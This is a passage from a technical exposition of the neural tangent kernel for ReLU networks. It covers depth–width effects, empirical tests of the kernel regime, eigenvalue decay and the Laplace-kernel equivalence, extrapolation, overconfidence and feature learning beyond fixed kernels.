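When σ_w² is below 2, the spread tends to zero even if depth and width grow together. This is the only case in which the limit kernel remains a safe approximation for very deep networks, but the kernel is stable here because it loses information about the input. The mean of the weights' contribution contains the factor (σ_w²/2)^(L−1), which shrinks geometrically with depth. In a deep network, the remainder comes from the biases of the last few layers, which affect all inputs in much the same way.

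Depth also affects how much the kernel changes during training. Hanin and Nica considered one gradient step on a single example with squared error. Relative to the kernel's mean, the average change in Θ̂(x, x) per unit of learning rate is of order

(L²/(m d)) e^(5L/m)

where d is the input dimension. At fixed depth this falls as 1/m. If depth, width and input dimension grow in proportion, it does not vanish. Seleznova and Kutyniok show that in the joint limit of depth and width, the relative change in the first step goes to infinity for σ_w² above 2 and to zero below it.

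Hanin and Nica add that ReLU networks are hard to train unless L/m is fairly small, and that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep. They conjecture that in an intermediate regime, with L/m small but not zero, a network trains stably and its kernel still adapts to the data.

St-Arnaud examines the opposite order of limits, in which the width is effectively infinite and the depth grows much more slowly. The kernel is then deterministic, but as the depth increases, kernel regression loses the ability to distinguish inputs outside the training set. St-Arnaud proves that the output of an infinitely wide ReLU network stays well behaved on large datasets if the depth and the stopping time grow with the dataset at suitable rates. Unlike earlier results of this kind, the theorem does not require the data distribution to have a density. It gives no guarantee for networks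 with a sizeable ratio of depth to width.

### How switching units change the kernel

In the bias-only networks of Chaudhari and Moura, the kernel changes only when a unit switches on or off, and then only slightly. Between switches, the network is a linear model whose features are the units' on–off states, and training is ordinary least squares.

The earlier argument that only units starting near zero can switch implies that at most about √m units switch per input. Chaudhari and Moura tested this on 30 training inputs in five dimensions with a smooth target, training each network for 3,000 steps.

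| Width | Switched units per training input | Share of all units | Kernel change during training | Initial distance from limit kernel | Gap to fixed-kernel prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 0.79% | 1.5% |

The last column shows the gap between the trained network's test predictions and those of a model that keeps every unit in its initial state, as a percentage of how far that model's predictions moved during training.

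Each fourfold increase in width roughly doubles the number of switches and halves the fraction of units that switch. The change in the kernel is smaller than the bound and falls approximately as m^(−0.75). A switch at x affects Θ̂(x, x′) only if the unit is also active at x′, and switches in opposite directions partly cancel.

At every width in the table, the initial kernel differs from its limit by more than it changes during training. For this problem, a width of about 4,000 keeps the change during training below 1 per cent, but getting the initial kernel within 1 per cent of the limit takes a width of about 16,000. Using the network's own kernel at initialisation instead of the limit, where it can be computed, therefore removes the larger of the two errors.

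The problem is easy, with few data points, a smooth target and weights that never move. The constant in the bound also grows with the number of examples and with training time. The theorem therefore covers training for any fixed time but not training to convergence.

### Early agreement with the linear model

In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared real networks with their linearised versions and found close agreement. In one test, they trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. Its outputs for individual images, its individual weights and its loss all stayed close to those of the linear model. The network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the limit kernel did, which fits the order of errors in the table above.

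Lee and colleagues also trained a wide residual network (a convolutional network whose layers add their output to their input) with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its training and accuracy curves closely followed those of the linearised model. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in the kernel regime.

These tests favoured the linear model, because they used learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation and widths large enough for the size of the dataset. Agreement with the linearised network is also a weaker result than agreement with the infinite-width Gaussian process, because the linearised network uses the finite network's own initial kernel and function.

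Wenger and colleagues tested a network commonly used for regression on real data, with three layers of width 128 and about 50,000 parameters. Its predictions and the error bars from its empirical kernel were very different from those of its infinite-width limit. Making the network ten times wider did not reduce the difference much.

### A stability condition that fails at width ten million

Wenger and colleagues also tested the kernel regime through a theorem about natural gradient descent. The theorem guarantees fast convergence if the kernel matrix at initialisation has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ_min and the Jacobian is stable around θ₀. Stability means that

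‖J(X, θ) − J(X, θ₀)‖ ≤ √λ_min / 6

for every θ within a distance of 3‖y − f₀(X)‖/√λ_min from θ₀. An infinitely wide network satisfies both conditions.

They began with a ReLU network with one hidden layer, training only its hidden weights on 16 points. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply to a clearly positive value at a width of around 500. But when they moved the parameters in random directions by the full permitted distance, the Jacobian changed by more than the limit at every width up to 10 million. Networks with three and five layers also failed. A wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude and did worse as they added data.

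The 16-point problem is harder than its size suggests, so the result is weaker evidence against the kernel regime than it appears. The inputs are drawn from the unit square and scaled to length 1, which puts them all on a quarter of a circle. The closest two are then typically about 0.006 radians apart. For a pair at a small angle α, λ_min is at most about α/2π, which is 0.001 here. The condition therefore allows the Jacobian to change by only about 0.005, or roughly 0.2 per cent of its size. Points that are almost identical after scaling can also have quite different labels, because the labels depend on the inputs' original positions.

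The condition is also stricter than the kernel regime requires. In the linearised model, the parameters move at most ‖y − f₀(X)‖/√λ_min, a third of the distance in the test, and they move in one particular direction rather than a random one. A network can therefore violate the condition and still train much like its kernel. The experiment does show that this convergence guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks of any realistic size. The theoretical bound on the Jacobian's change shrinks slowly, as m^(−1/6), the same rate as the earlier bound on the gap between a ReLU network and its first-order expansion.

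### How far parameters move in practice

A more direct measure is the distance between the final and initial parameters, divided by the norm of the initial parameter vector. Wenger and colleagues tracked this ratio in experiments on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks as a network learns new ones. In the kernel regime, the ratio should approach zero as the width grows, and very wide networks should forget less.

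A small fully connected ReLU network behaved as expected on nine versions of MNIST, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The wider it was, the less its parameters moved and the less it forgot. The researchers then trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with the classes split into successive tasks. With five passes through the data per task, forgetting fell with width, but mainly because the wider networks had learned each task less well. With 50 passes, forgetting no longer fell with width, and the relative movement of the parameters stayed large even in networks wider than those practitioners use.

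These residual networks were clearly outside the kernel regime, but the training settings may explain this better than insufficient width. Training used weight decay with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, which together shrink each weight towards zero by about 10⁻⁴ of its value per step. The 50 passes through CIFAR-10, in batches of 128, take about 19,500 steps. If no gradient opposed it, weight decay alone would reduce the initial weights to e^(−1.95), or 14 per cent, of their starting values, whatever the width. Five passes would leave 82 per cent. The small network had the same decay coefficient but a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so decay would have changed its weights by less than 1 per cent.

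The optimiser settings therefore probably explain part of the contrast between the two architectures. A cleaner test would leave out weight decay, or replace it with the penalty from the section on Gaussian processes, which pulls parameters towards their initial values instead of zero. The finding is still useful as a description of networks that people train in practice, since weight decay is standard.

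Measurements of hidden units are also hard to interpret. St-Arnaud trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a text dataset at widths of 10,000 and 30,000. In the kernel regime, the change in each unit of the last hidden layer should shrink by a factor of about √3 between these widths, while the total change across the layer should level off. Instead, the average of the largest single-unit change rose from 0.096 to 0.138, and the total rose from 4.9 to 10.6. The experiment supports the claim that the layer as a whole keeps changing in wide networks, but it gives no evidence at these two widths that individual changes vanish.

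The kernel can change a lot early in training and still become nearly constant later. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, studied small networks that physicists use to infer how the constituents of a proton share its momentum. These networks have hidden layers of only 25 and 20 units and use tanh, a smooth activation. The kernel changed considerably at first, with some of its small eigenvalues growing, and then became approximately constant. After that, the closed-form solution described the rest of training. For such a network, the initial kernel is the wrong surrogate, but a kernel from later in training may work.

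### Networks trained on data from their own kernel

Liu and colleagues ran what looks like the most direct test of the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression. They trained wide networks on targets drawn from a Gaussian process whose kernel was the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The inputs were 15-dimensional unit vectors. The table gives the root mean squared test errors, averaged over 50 repetitions.

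| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ReLU network, width 10,000 | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel, same form as the one that generated the data | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Tangent kernel of Jacot and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Tangent kernel without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

A Laplacian kernel, which has no connection to neural networks, had an error of 0.104. The standard errors are about 0.002 for the networks and below 0.001 for the kernels, so the gap is not due to chance.

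Liu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the equivalence. One is that the NNGP kernel predicts as well as the tangent kernels, although it describes untrained networks. This argument is mistaken, because regression with the NNGP kernel also uses the training labels. It gives the average prediction of wide networks in which only the last layer is trained. The similar errors show only that the kernels suit these data about equally well.

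Another is that a second hidden layer lowered the networks' error by about 7 per cent but left most kernels' errors unchanged. However, the two-layer networks also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of training time.

The remaining reason, the threefold gap in error, is more serious. The data favour the kernel by construction, because when the targets come from a Gaussian process, no predictor has a lower expected squared error than regression with that process's own kernel. If the equivalence holds, a trained network should still come close to kernel regression, apart from the effect of its random initial function.

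The results of He and colleagues limit how much that random function can add to the error. The kernel's mean squared error, 0.063² ≈ 0.004, estimates the average variance of the NTK posterior, because the targets are draws from the matching prior. The ensemble variance is never larger than the posterior variance. A single wide network with a matching architecture, trained to convergence, should therefore have a mean squared error of at most 0.008 (a root mean squared error of 0.089). The measured mean squared error is 0.043 (a root mean squared error of 0.207), so initialisation can explain at most about a tenth of the excess over the kernel's error.

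Unfinished training is a more plausible explanation. With this experiment's settings, the target has a variance of about 4.07 at each input. Expanding the generating kernel in the inner product of the two inputs shows that constant and linear functions account for about 3.90 of it. These functions have the largest eigenvalues, so a network learns them first. A model that learned only these functions would have an error of around 0.4. The networks' error was 0.207, so they had also learned most of the remaining nonlinear part, but not all of it. Gradient descent would produce this result if it stopped before the functions with small eigenvalues had converged.

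This explanation fits the numbers but is not proven, since a real departure from the kernel could also leave errors in the nonlinear part. The training error would help distinguish the two. Under kernel regression with a positive λ_min, it should fall to zero, so a training error well above zero would show that the networks had not finished learning. If the training error were close to zero and the test error remained at 0.2, the equivalence would have failed at width 10,000.

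## Which functions does the ReLU kernel favour, and does depth change them?

Infinitely many functions fit a finite training set exactly, and the kernel determines which one a wide network converges to. The kernel's eigenvalues describe this inductive bias. For inputs of length 1, the ReLU kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, which makes its eigenvalues easy to analyse.

### Frequencies on the circle and the sphere

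When many training inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix approach the kernel's eigenfunctions. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the eigenfunctions are the constant function and the waves sin kθ and cos kθ. In higher dimensions they are the spherical harmonics, polynomials whose degree k corresponds to frequency. Every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs has these eigenfunctions, so such kernels differ only in their eigenvalues.

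On the circle, the eigenvalue for frequency k is

λ_k = (1/π) ∫₀^π Θ(α) cos(kα) dα

where α is the angle between the inputs. The table gives the results for one hidden layer with standard Gaussian weights, without biases and with trainable hidden biases that start at zero.

| Frequency k | No biases | Hidden biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.304 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 0.0788 |
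| 3 | 0 | 0.0113 |
| 4 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

Gradient descent learns a pattern in a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the pattern's kernel eigenvalue, so a network with biases takes about 74 times as long to learn frequency 10 as frequency 2. A network without biases never learns frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) explains these missing odd frequencies by splitting the activation into ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A network with one hidden layer and no biases is therefore a linear function plus an even one, which takes the same value at x and −x.

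With biases, the eigenvalues approach 1/(π²k²) as k grows. In d input dimensions they fall as k⁻ᵈ. This decay comes from a corner in the kernel at α = 0, where α is the angle between two inputs. When α is small, a fraction α/π of the units is active on one input but not the other, so the kernel falls linearly from its peak, as 1 − α/(2π). Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove that such corners determine the decay. If the kernel contains a term tᵛ for two inputs with cosine 1 − t, and v is not a whole number, the eigenvalues generally fall as k^(−d−2v+1). The tangent kernel has v = ½, which gives k⁻ᵈ. The NNGP kernel has v = 3/2 and decays faster, as k^(−d−2). The Gaussian kernel exp(−½‖x − x′‖²) has no corner, and its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k.

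The corner also affects draws from a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel as its covariance. The variance of f(x) − f(x′) is 2 − 2Θ, which is about α/π for nearby inputs. A variance proportional to distance is typical of a random walk, so these draws are continuous but very jagged. Draws from the NNGP kernel, which describe untrained networks, are smoother because the variance of the same difference is only about α²/2 for nearby inputs.

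There are also many independent harmonics at high frequencies. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, there are 307,719 of degree 2. If images were spread evenly over the sphere, 50,000 examples could not determine a general quadratic function. Kernels classify MNIST well because its images vary mainly along a few directions.

### Equivalence with the Laplace kernel

The Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), a standard kernel with one adjustable constant c, falls linearly near its peak, so on the sphere it has the same type of corner as the ReLU kernel. Geifman et al. (2020) proved in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that the eigenvalues of both kernels decay at the same rate, k⁻ᵈ. Gradient descent therefore needs on the order of kᵈ steps to learn frequency k with either kernel, whereas with the Gaussian kernel the number grows exponentially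 with k.

The equivalence concerns the kernel's function space, known as its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Write a function as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients aᵢ. Its squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ

and the space contains every function for which this sum is finite. Noiseless kernel regression returns the function of smallest norm that fits the data, so high frequencies, with their small eigenvalues, are expensive. Membership requires roughly d/2 derivatives. In three or more dimensions even a single ReLU unit is not smooth enough to belong, because of its kink, and the next section takes up what that means for learning.

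Geifman and colleagues showed that the ReLU and Laplace kernels have the same function space for one hidden layer with biases, and that the space of a deeper ReLU kernel is at least as large. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that it is no larger. They expanded both kernels as power series in the cosine u and showed that the coefficients of uⁿ shrink at rate n^(−3/2) or faster. A large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore exceeds the ReLU kernel in every coefficient, so the Laplace kernel's space contains the ReLU kernel's.

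### What "the same space" does and does not imply

If two kernels have the same reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the same functions have finite norm under both, and the ratio of the two norms stays between two positive constants. Results about how fast the error falls with more data then apply to both kernels, up to constant factors.

However, the constants can be large, and predictions from a finite dataset depend on them. The ReLU kernel with two hidden layers and the Laplace kernels with c = 1 and c = 5 all have the same function space on the sphere. In the earlier example with two orthogonal training points, the ReLU kernel predicts 0.484 at the midpoint, while the Laplace kernel predicts 0.374 with c = 1 and 0.022 with c = 5.

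Similar accuracy on real data is also weak evidence that two kernels are equivalent. On 90 small classification datasets, Geifman and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81.95 per cent for the tangent kernel, 81.12 for the Laplace kernel and 81.03 for the Gaussian kernel, even though the Gaussian kernel's function space is much smaller. Lencevičius (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, tuned the two kernels to match each other and found that the size of the bias term was important for a close match.

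### What depth changes

Bietti and Bach proved that the eigenvalues of ReLU kernels with two or more hidden layers decay as k⁻ᵈ. Adding a layer combines the functions that produced the original corner and gives a corner of the same type, so the decay rate stays the same. The eigenvalues for one hidden layer also decay at this rate once biases supply the missing odd frequencies. Deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer units than shallow ones, but the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network gains no new functions from depth. The proof does not cover convolutional networks.

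Depth does change the constants. By Chen and Xu's expansion near u = 1, the kernel with L hidden layers and no biases, divided by its peak value, falls as 1 − L‖x − x′‖/(2π). Close to the peak it therefore matches a Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖) with c = L/(2π). A deeper kernel is more sharply peaked and gives high frequencies more weight, in proportion to L.

At ordinary depths, adding layers has little effect on accuracy. Bietti and Bach classified MNIST with tangent kernels of one to four hidden layers and got test accuracies between 98.46 and 98.53 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, accuracy fell slightly with depth, from 90.65 to 90.50 per cent. Liu and colleagues also found that a second hidden layer barely changed their kernel errors.

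### Why very deep kernels degenerate

Each ReLU layer makes the signals for different inputs more alike. If the cosine between two signals is 1 − t, Bietti and Bach's expansion shows that the next layer reduces the gap t to about

t − (2√2/3π) t^(3/2)

The cosine similarity between two inputs' hidden representations moves closer to 1 with every layer, but more and more slowly, and after l layers the gap is roughly 9π²/(2l²). About 1 − 3/l of the units that are active on one input are then also active on the other. Putting this into the recursion for the tangent kernel shows that, as depth grows, its value for any two distinct inputs tends to one quarter of its peak.

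The table shows the two-point example at increasing depths, for networks without biases and with weights scaled to keep the signal's length constant. The second column gives the cosine between the last-layer signals of the two training inputs. The kernel values are fractions of the peak.

| Hidden layers | Cosine in the last layer | Θ between training inputs | Θ to the test input | Prediction at the midpoint |
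|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.327 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

In the infinite-depth limit, the kernel matrix is ¾ times the identity plus ¼ in every entry. This matrix is invertible, so the model still fits every training label. At every other input, it predicts the sum of the labels divided by n + 3, where n is the number of training points. The NNGP kernel degenerates more severely, because all the entries of its matrix tend to the same value and the matrix becomes singular. St-Arnaud's proposed scaling of depth with dataset size avoids this collapse.

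The collapse is consistent with the function space being the same at every finite depth, because the constants relating the norms at different depths grow without bound as depth increases.

### Other activations

Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the analysis to most of the common activations. They define an activation's smoothness s as the order of its lowest derivative that jumps at zero, so ReLU has s = 1. For networks with biases, the tangent kernel's space contains the functions with about d/2 + s − 1 derivatives, and the NNGP kernel's space requires one more derivative.

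| Activation | Smoothness s | Decay of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues | Effect of depth on the function space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | k⁻ᵈ | None |
| CELU | 2 | k^(−d−2) | None |
| tanh, GELU, SiLU | Infinite | Faster than any power | Not settled |
| Polynomial of degree q | Infinite | Zero above degree qᴸ | More functions with each layer |

Depth therefore adds no functions for any activation with a finite s of at least 1, but it does for polynomial activations, because each layer multiplies the highest degree the network can represent by q. Smoother activations also make high frequencies slower to learn, so replacing ReLU with GELU in a surrogate can change the prior more than adding several ReLU layers.

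### Extrapolation along straight lines

So far every input has had length 1. Without biases, scaling the input of a ReLU network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, and the kernel inherits this property:

Θ(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ Θ(u)

The ReLU kernel's prior variance at x is proportional to ‖x‖², so the prior standard deviation grows linearly with distance from the origin. Its mean prediction satisfies f(tx) = t f(x) for every t > 0. The Laplace kernel, by contrast, depends only on the distance between inputs, so its predictions return to the prior mean and variance far from the data.

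Geifman and colleagues show that initializing the biases at zero adds a term to the kernel that does not depend on the inputs' lengths. Along any ray from the origin, the prediction is then a straight line, at + b at distance t, even within the range of the training data. The kernel therefore cannot fit three points on one ray unless their labels lie on a line. Random initial biases remove this restriction because the units no longer all switch at the origin. Predictions can then curve near the data and straighten out farther away. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that extrapolation is quadratic for inputs very close to the origin.

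Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the predictions of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer approach a straight line along every direction. At distance t, the slope differs from its final value by order 1/t. They also trained finite ReLU networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variance.

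This agreement only partly supports the kernel. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so it must eventually become linear in any direction, whether or not it is in the kernel regime. Beyond that, the result shows that this happens very close to the training data. A stronger test would compare the slopes of trained networks with those the kernel predicts.

Straight-line extrapolation failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, but it can be right for linear ones. Xu and colleagues prove that 2d training examples are enough to extrapolate a linear target exactly, if they are d orthogonal vectors and their negatives. In a kernel without biases, the even part cancels because opposite inputs have opposite labels. This leaves the odd part, Θ(u) − Θ(−u), which equals the linear function u. When the training inputs covered only some directions, for example because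 one coordinate was constant, the trained networks extrapolated poorly even on linear targets.

The kernel's growth with distance from the origin also affects predictions between training points. In *Latent-MoE*, Wang and Perdikaris (2026) show that, for one-dimensional inputs, the kernel's value for two nearby points grows as x². If x is time, data from late times disproportionately influence predictions at all other times. They propose this as one reason that networks trained to solve differential equations fail when the physics changes over time. Because the effect depends on the origin, shifting the inputs changes the surrogate's predictions.

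### Confidence far from the data

Linear growth is a more serious problem in classification. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 100 per cent. The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same slope in the outermost linear pieces, so it applies to trained networks of any width. Dividing the outputs by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not prevent this. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded.

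A Gaussian process surrogate adds a variance, which only partly reduces overconfidence on large inputs. Suppose the output in the two-point example is the log-odds of class 1, and the midpoint input is scaled by t. The mean is 0.555t, so the confidence of a network with that output tends to 1 as t grows. Under the NTK posterior, the standard deviation is 0.536t. The probability averaged over the posterior therefore tends to 85 per cent, the posterior probability that the output is positive. It doesn't return to 50 per cent because the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to t.

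The surrogate does no better than the network at large multiples of a training input x₁. Without biases in the ReLU kernel, whether the posterior variance at an input is zero depends only on the input's direction, however far it is from the training data. If the labels are noiseless and x₁ has label 1, the variance is zero at x₁ and also at 1,000x₁, where the model predicts 1,000 with complete certainty.

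Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, identify the same limitation in finite Bayesian ReLU networks, whose output variance grows quadratically with distance. They add a different Gaussian process, made from infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows cubically. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, so confidence falls to its minimum far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to limit confidence there.

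Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input to a standard size, can also stop the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such operation anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network bounds Θ(x, x), and with it the mean prediction, for inputs of any size. In the paper's experiments with one-dimensional data and two layers of 128 units, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks levelled off. Levelling off is safer, but wrong when the trend continues, as it did for one of the three targets.

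### Predicting learning curves

Once the eigenvalues are known, it is possible to estimate how many examples kernel regression needs. In the equations that several groups have derived, regression on n random, noiseless examples recovers on average a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target's coefficient on eigenfunction i. The threshold κ solves

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

For 20 random points on the circle and the kernel with hidden biases, κ is about 0.0026, so regression recovers 97% of a component at frequency 2, 61% at frequency 5 and 29% at frequency 10. Similar formulas give the test error.

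Real data do not cover a sphere evenly, so the eigenvalues used to require building and diagonalising a large kernel matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, approximate them from the covariance of the data. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian data, in these directions. A product with degree a₁ in direction 1, a₂ in direction 2 and so on has eigenvalue

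λ = c_ℓ γ₁^a₁ γ₂^a₂ …, where ℓ = a₁ + a₂ + …

The constants c_ℓ come from the kernel's power series at the typical length of an input. In this formula, a pattern's eigenvalue depends on its degree and on the input variance along its directions, instead of on its frequency. If γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.05 and c₁ = c₂, a quadratic pattern in direction 1 has eigenvalue 0.25c₁ and a linear pattern in direction 2 has eigenvalue 0.05c₁, so regression learns the quadratic pattern first.

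Karkada and colleagues used this formula and a Hermite decomposition of the labels to accurately predict test error against sample size on CIFAR-5m (a larger set of CIFAR-like images), street-number photographs and ImageNet, without computing a kernel matrix. They prove the approximation only for Gaussian data, in two limiting cases of the kernel, so its success on images is an empirical finding and may not extend to less Gaussian data. They also found that fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-5m outside the kernel regime learned the polynomials in the order that the formula predicts for kernel regression.

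## What do trained ReLU networks learn that a fixed kernel cannot?

The eigenvalues in the previous section depend on the architecture and the input distribution, but not on the labels. A network in the kernel regime therefore uses the same features for every task. Outside that regime, training changes the hidden units to fit the labels. This effect is easiest to calculate for a network with a single scalar input, where each ReLU unit bends the function at one point.

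### Kinks that move and kinks that stay

Write the network as f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ ReLU(aⱼx − bⱼ). Unit j has its kink at x = bⱼ/aⱼ, where it changes the slope of f by cⱼ|aⱼ|. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked how large the weights must be for a network with unlimited units to compute a given function. They measure size by half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the biases. Multiplying aⱼ and bⱼ by a positive constant and dividing cⱼ by it does not change the function, and the sum is smallest when |aⱼ| = |cⱼ|. Unit j then costs |aⱼcⱼ|, which is exactly the size of its change in slope. The cheapest network for f has a cost of

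max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total curvature, which adds up every change of slope, whether sudden or gradual. The other term matters for nearly straight functions. For example, the line f(x) = x has no curvature, but the formula still gives 2 because representing the line takes two units. The formula also gives 2 for |x|, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at 0.

Now suppose that the kinks cannot move and only the output weights cⱼ train, starting near zero. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove that an infinitely wide network then converges to the fit with the smallest value of

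∫ f″(x)² / ν(x) dx

where ν is the density of kinks along the x-axis. Under this cost |x| is infinitely expensive. To see why, spread the kinks evenly between −1 and 1, so that ν = ½, and let the slope change from −1 to 1 gradually over a window of width w. The second derivative is 2/w inside the window. The total curvature is 2 for any w, but the cost with fixed kinks is 8/w, which is 80 for w = 0.1 and 800 for w = 0.01. Only units with kinks inside the window can help to bend the function there. As the window narrows, fewer units share the work, and the sum of their squared weights grows. A network with movable kinks simply puts two of them at zero.

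Minimising the total curvature ∫|f″| and minimising ∫f″² give different predictions from the same data. Suppose the training points lie on |x| at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Any fit has average slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its slope must change by at least 2. The change is exactly 2 only if the slope is −1 everywhere on the left and 1 everywhere on the right, so |x| is the only fit that minimises total curvature. Minimising ∫f″² instead gives a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with total curvature 3.77. It predicts 0.34 at x = 0.5, where the target is 0.5, and 1.55 at x = 1.5, where the target is 1.5.

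A function with low total curvature can bend gradually instead of at sharp corners. If the slopes between neighbouring points keep rising, all convex curves through the points with the same slopes at both ends have the same total curvature, whether they bend gradually or at corners. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units and a slight penalty on the weights. The two networks computed visibly different functions, both with the lowest possible penalty.

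These results describe the network with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may not find without a penalty on the weights. Williams and colleagues analyse gradient flow and show that cⱼ² − aⱼ² − bⱼ² stays constant for every unit during training. The gradient with respect to aⱼ and bⱼ is proportional to cⱼ, so if units start with large aⱼ and bⱼ and a small cⱼ, their kinks hardly move and the trained function is a smooth spline. If cⱼ starts much larger than aⱼ and bⱼ, the kinks move easily. They then collect at training points where the error is large and opposite in sign to the errors nearby, and the function becomes nearly piecewise linear. In one experiment, the researchers fitted samples of a sine wave and moved gradually from the first kind of initialisation to the second. The fit changed from a smooth curve to straight segments, with kinks clustered at the data points. The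 spline may well fit a target like a sine wave better, and Williams and colleagues see no clear advantage for either regime in one dimension.

|x| has infinite norm when only the output weights train. When the hidden layer trains too, the tangent kernel also contains the derivatives with respect to aⱼ and bⱼ, which jump at the kink. The norm of |x| then includes a term in f′² and is finite. But in three or more dimensions, as the previous section explained, even a single ReLU unit has infinite norm under the tangent kernel. A trained network can compute the same function with one unit, and the corresponding norm for trained networks is 1 if the unit's input weight vector and output weight have length 1.

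In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019) extend the curvature cost to any input dimension. A unit's kink then runs along a hyperplane, so their formula uses the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. They prove that sufficiently smooth functions have a finite cost.

### Targets that depend on few directions

When the input has many dimensions, moving a kink mostly means turning the unit's weight vector. This matters when the target depends on only a few directions of the input, because random weight vectors almost never point close to any particular direction. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given one has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an angle of 45 degrees would be about 22 standard deviations from the mean.

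Gradient descent can turn the units' weight vectors towards the direction on which the target depends. Suppose that the inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is g(w*·x) for some direction w*, and the network's output starts near zero. The first step changes the weight vector of unit j by a multiple of aⱼ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples on which the unit is active. If the labels average to zero, this sum points roughly along w*, so every unit's weight vector gains a component along w*.

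Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, observed this alignment. They trained ReLU networks with 20 hidden units on 15 two-dimensional points labelled by a network of three units. When the initial weights were small, the hidden units lined up with the directions of those three units. With large initial weights, the networks also fitted the training data, but their units hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 units, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it reached that of the linearised network.

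Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, calculate how many examples the fixed kernel needs. Their inputs have d dimensions, and the target depends only on a signal subspace of dimension d₀, which is much smaller. Each coordinate has variance r² inside the subspace and 1 outside it. The result depends on an effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

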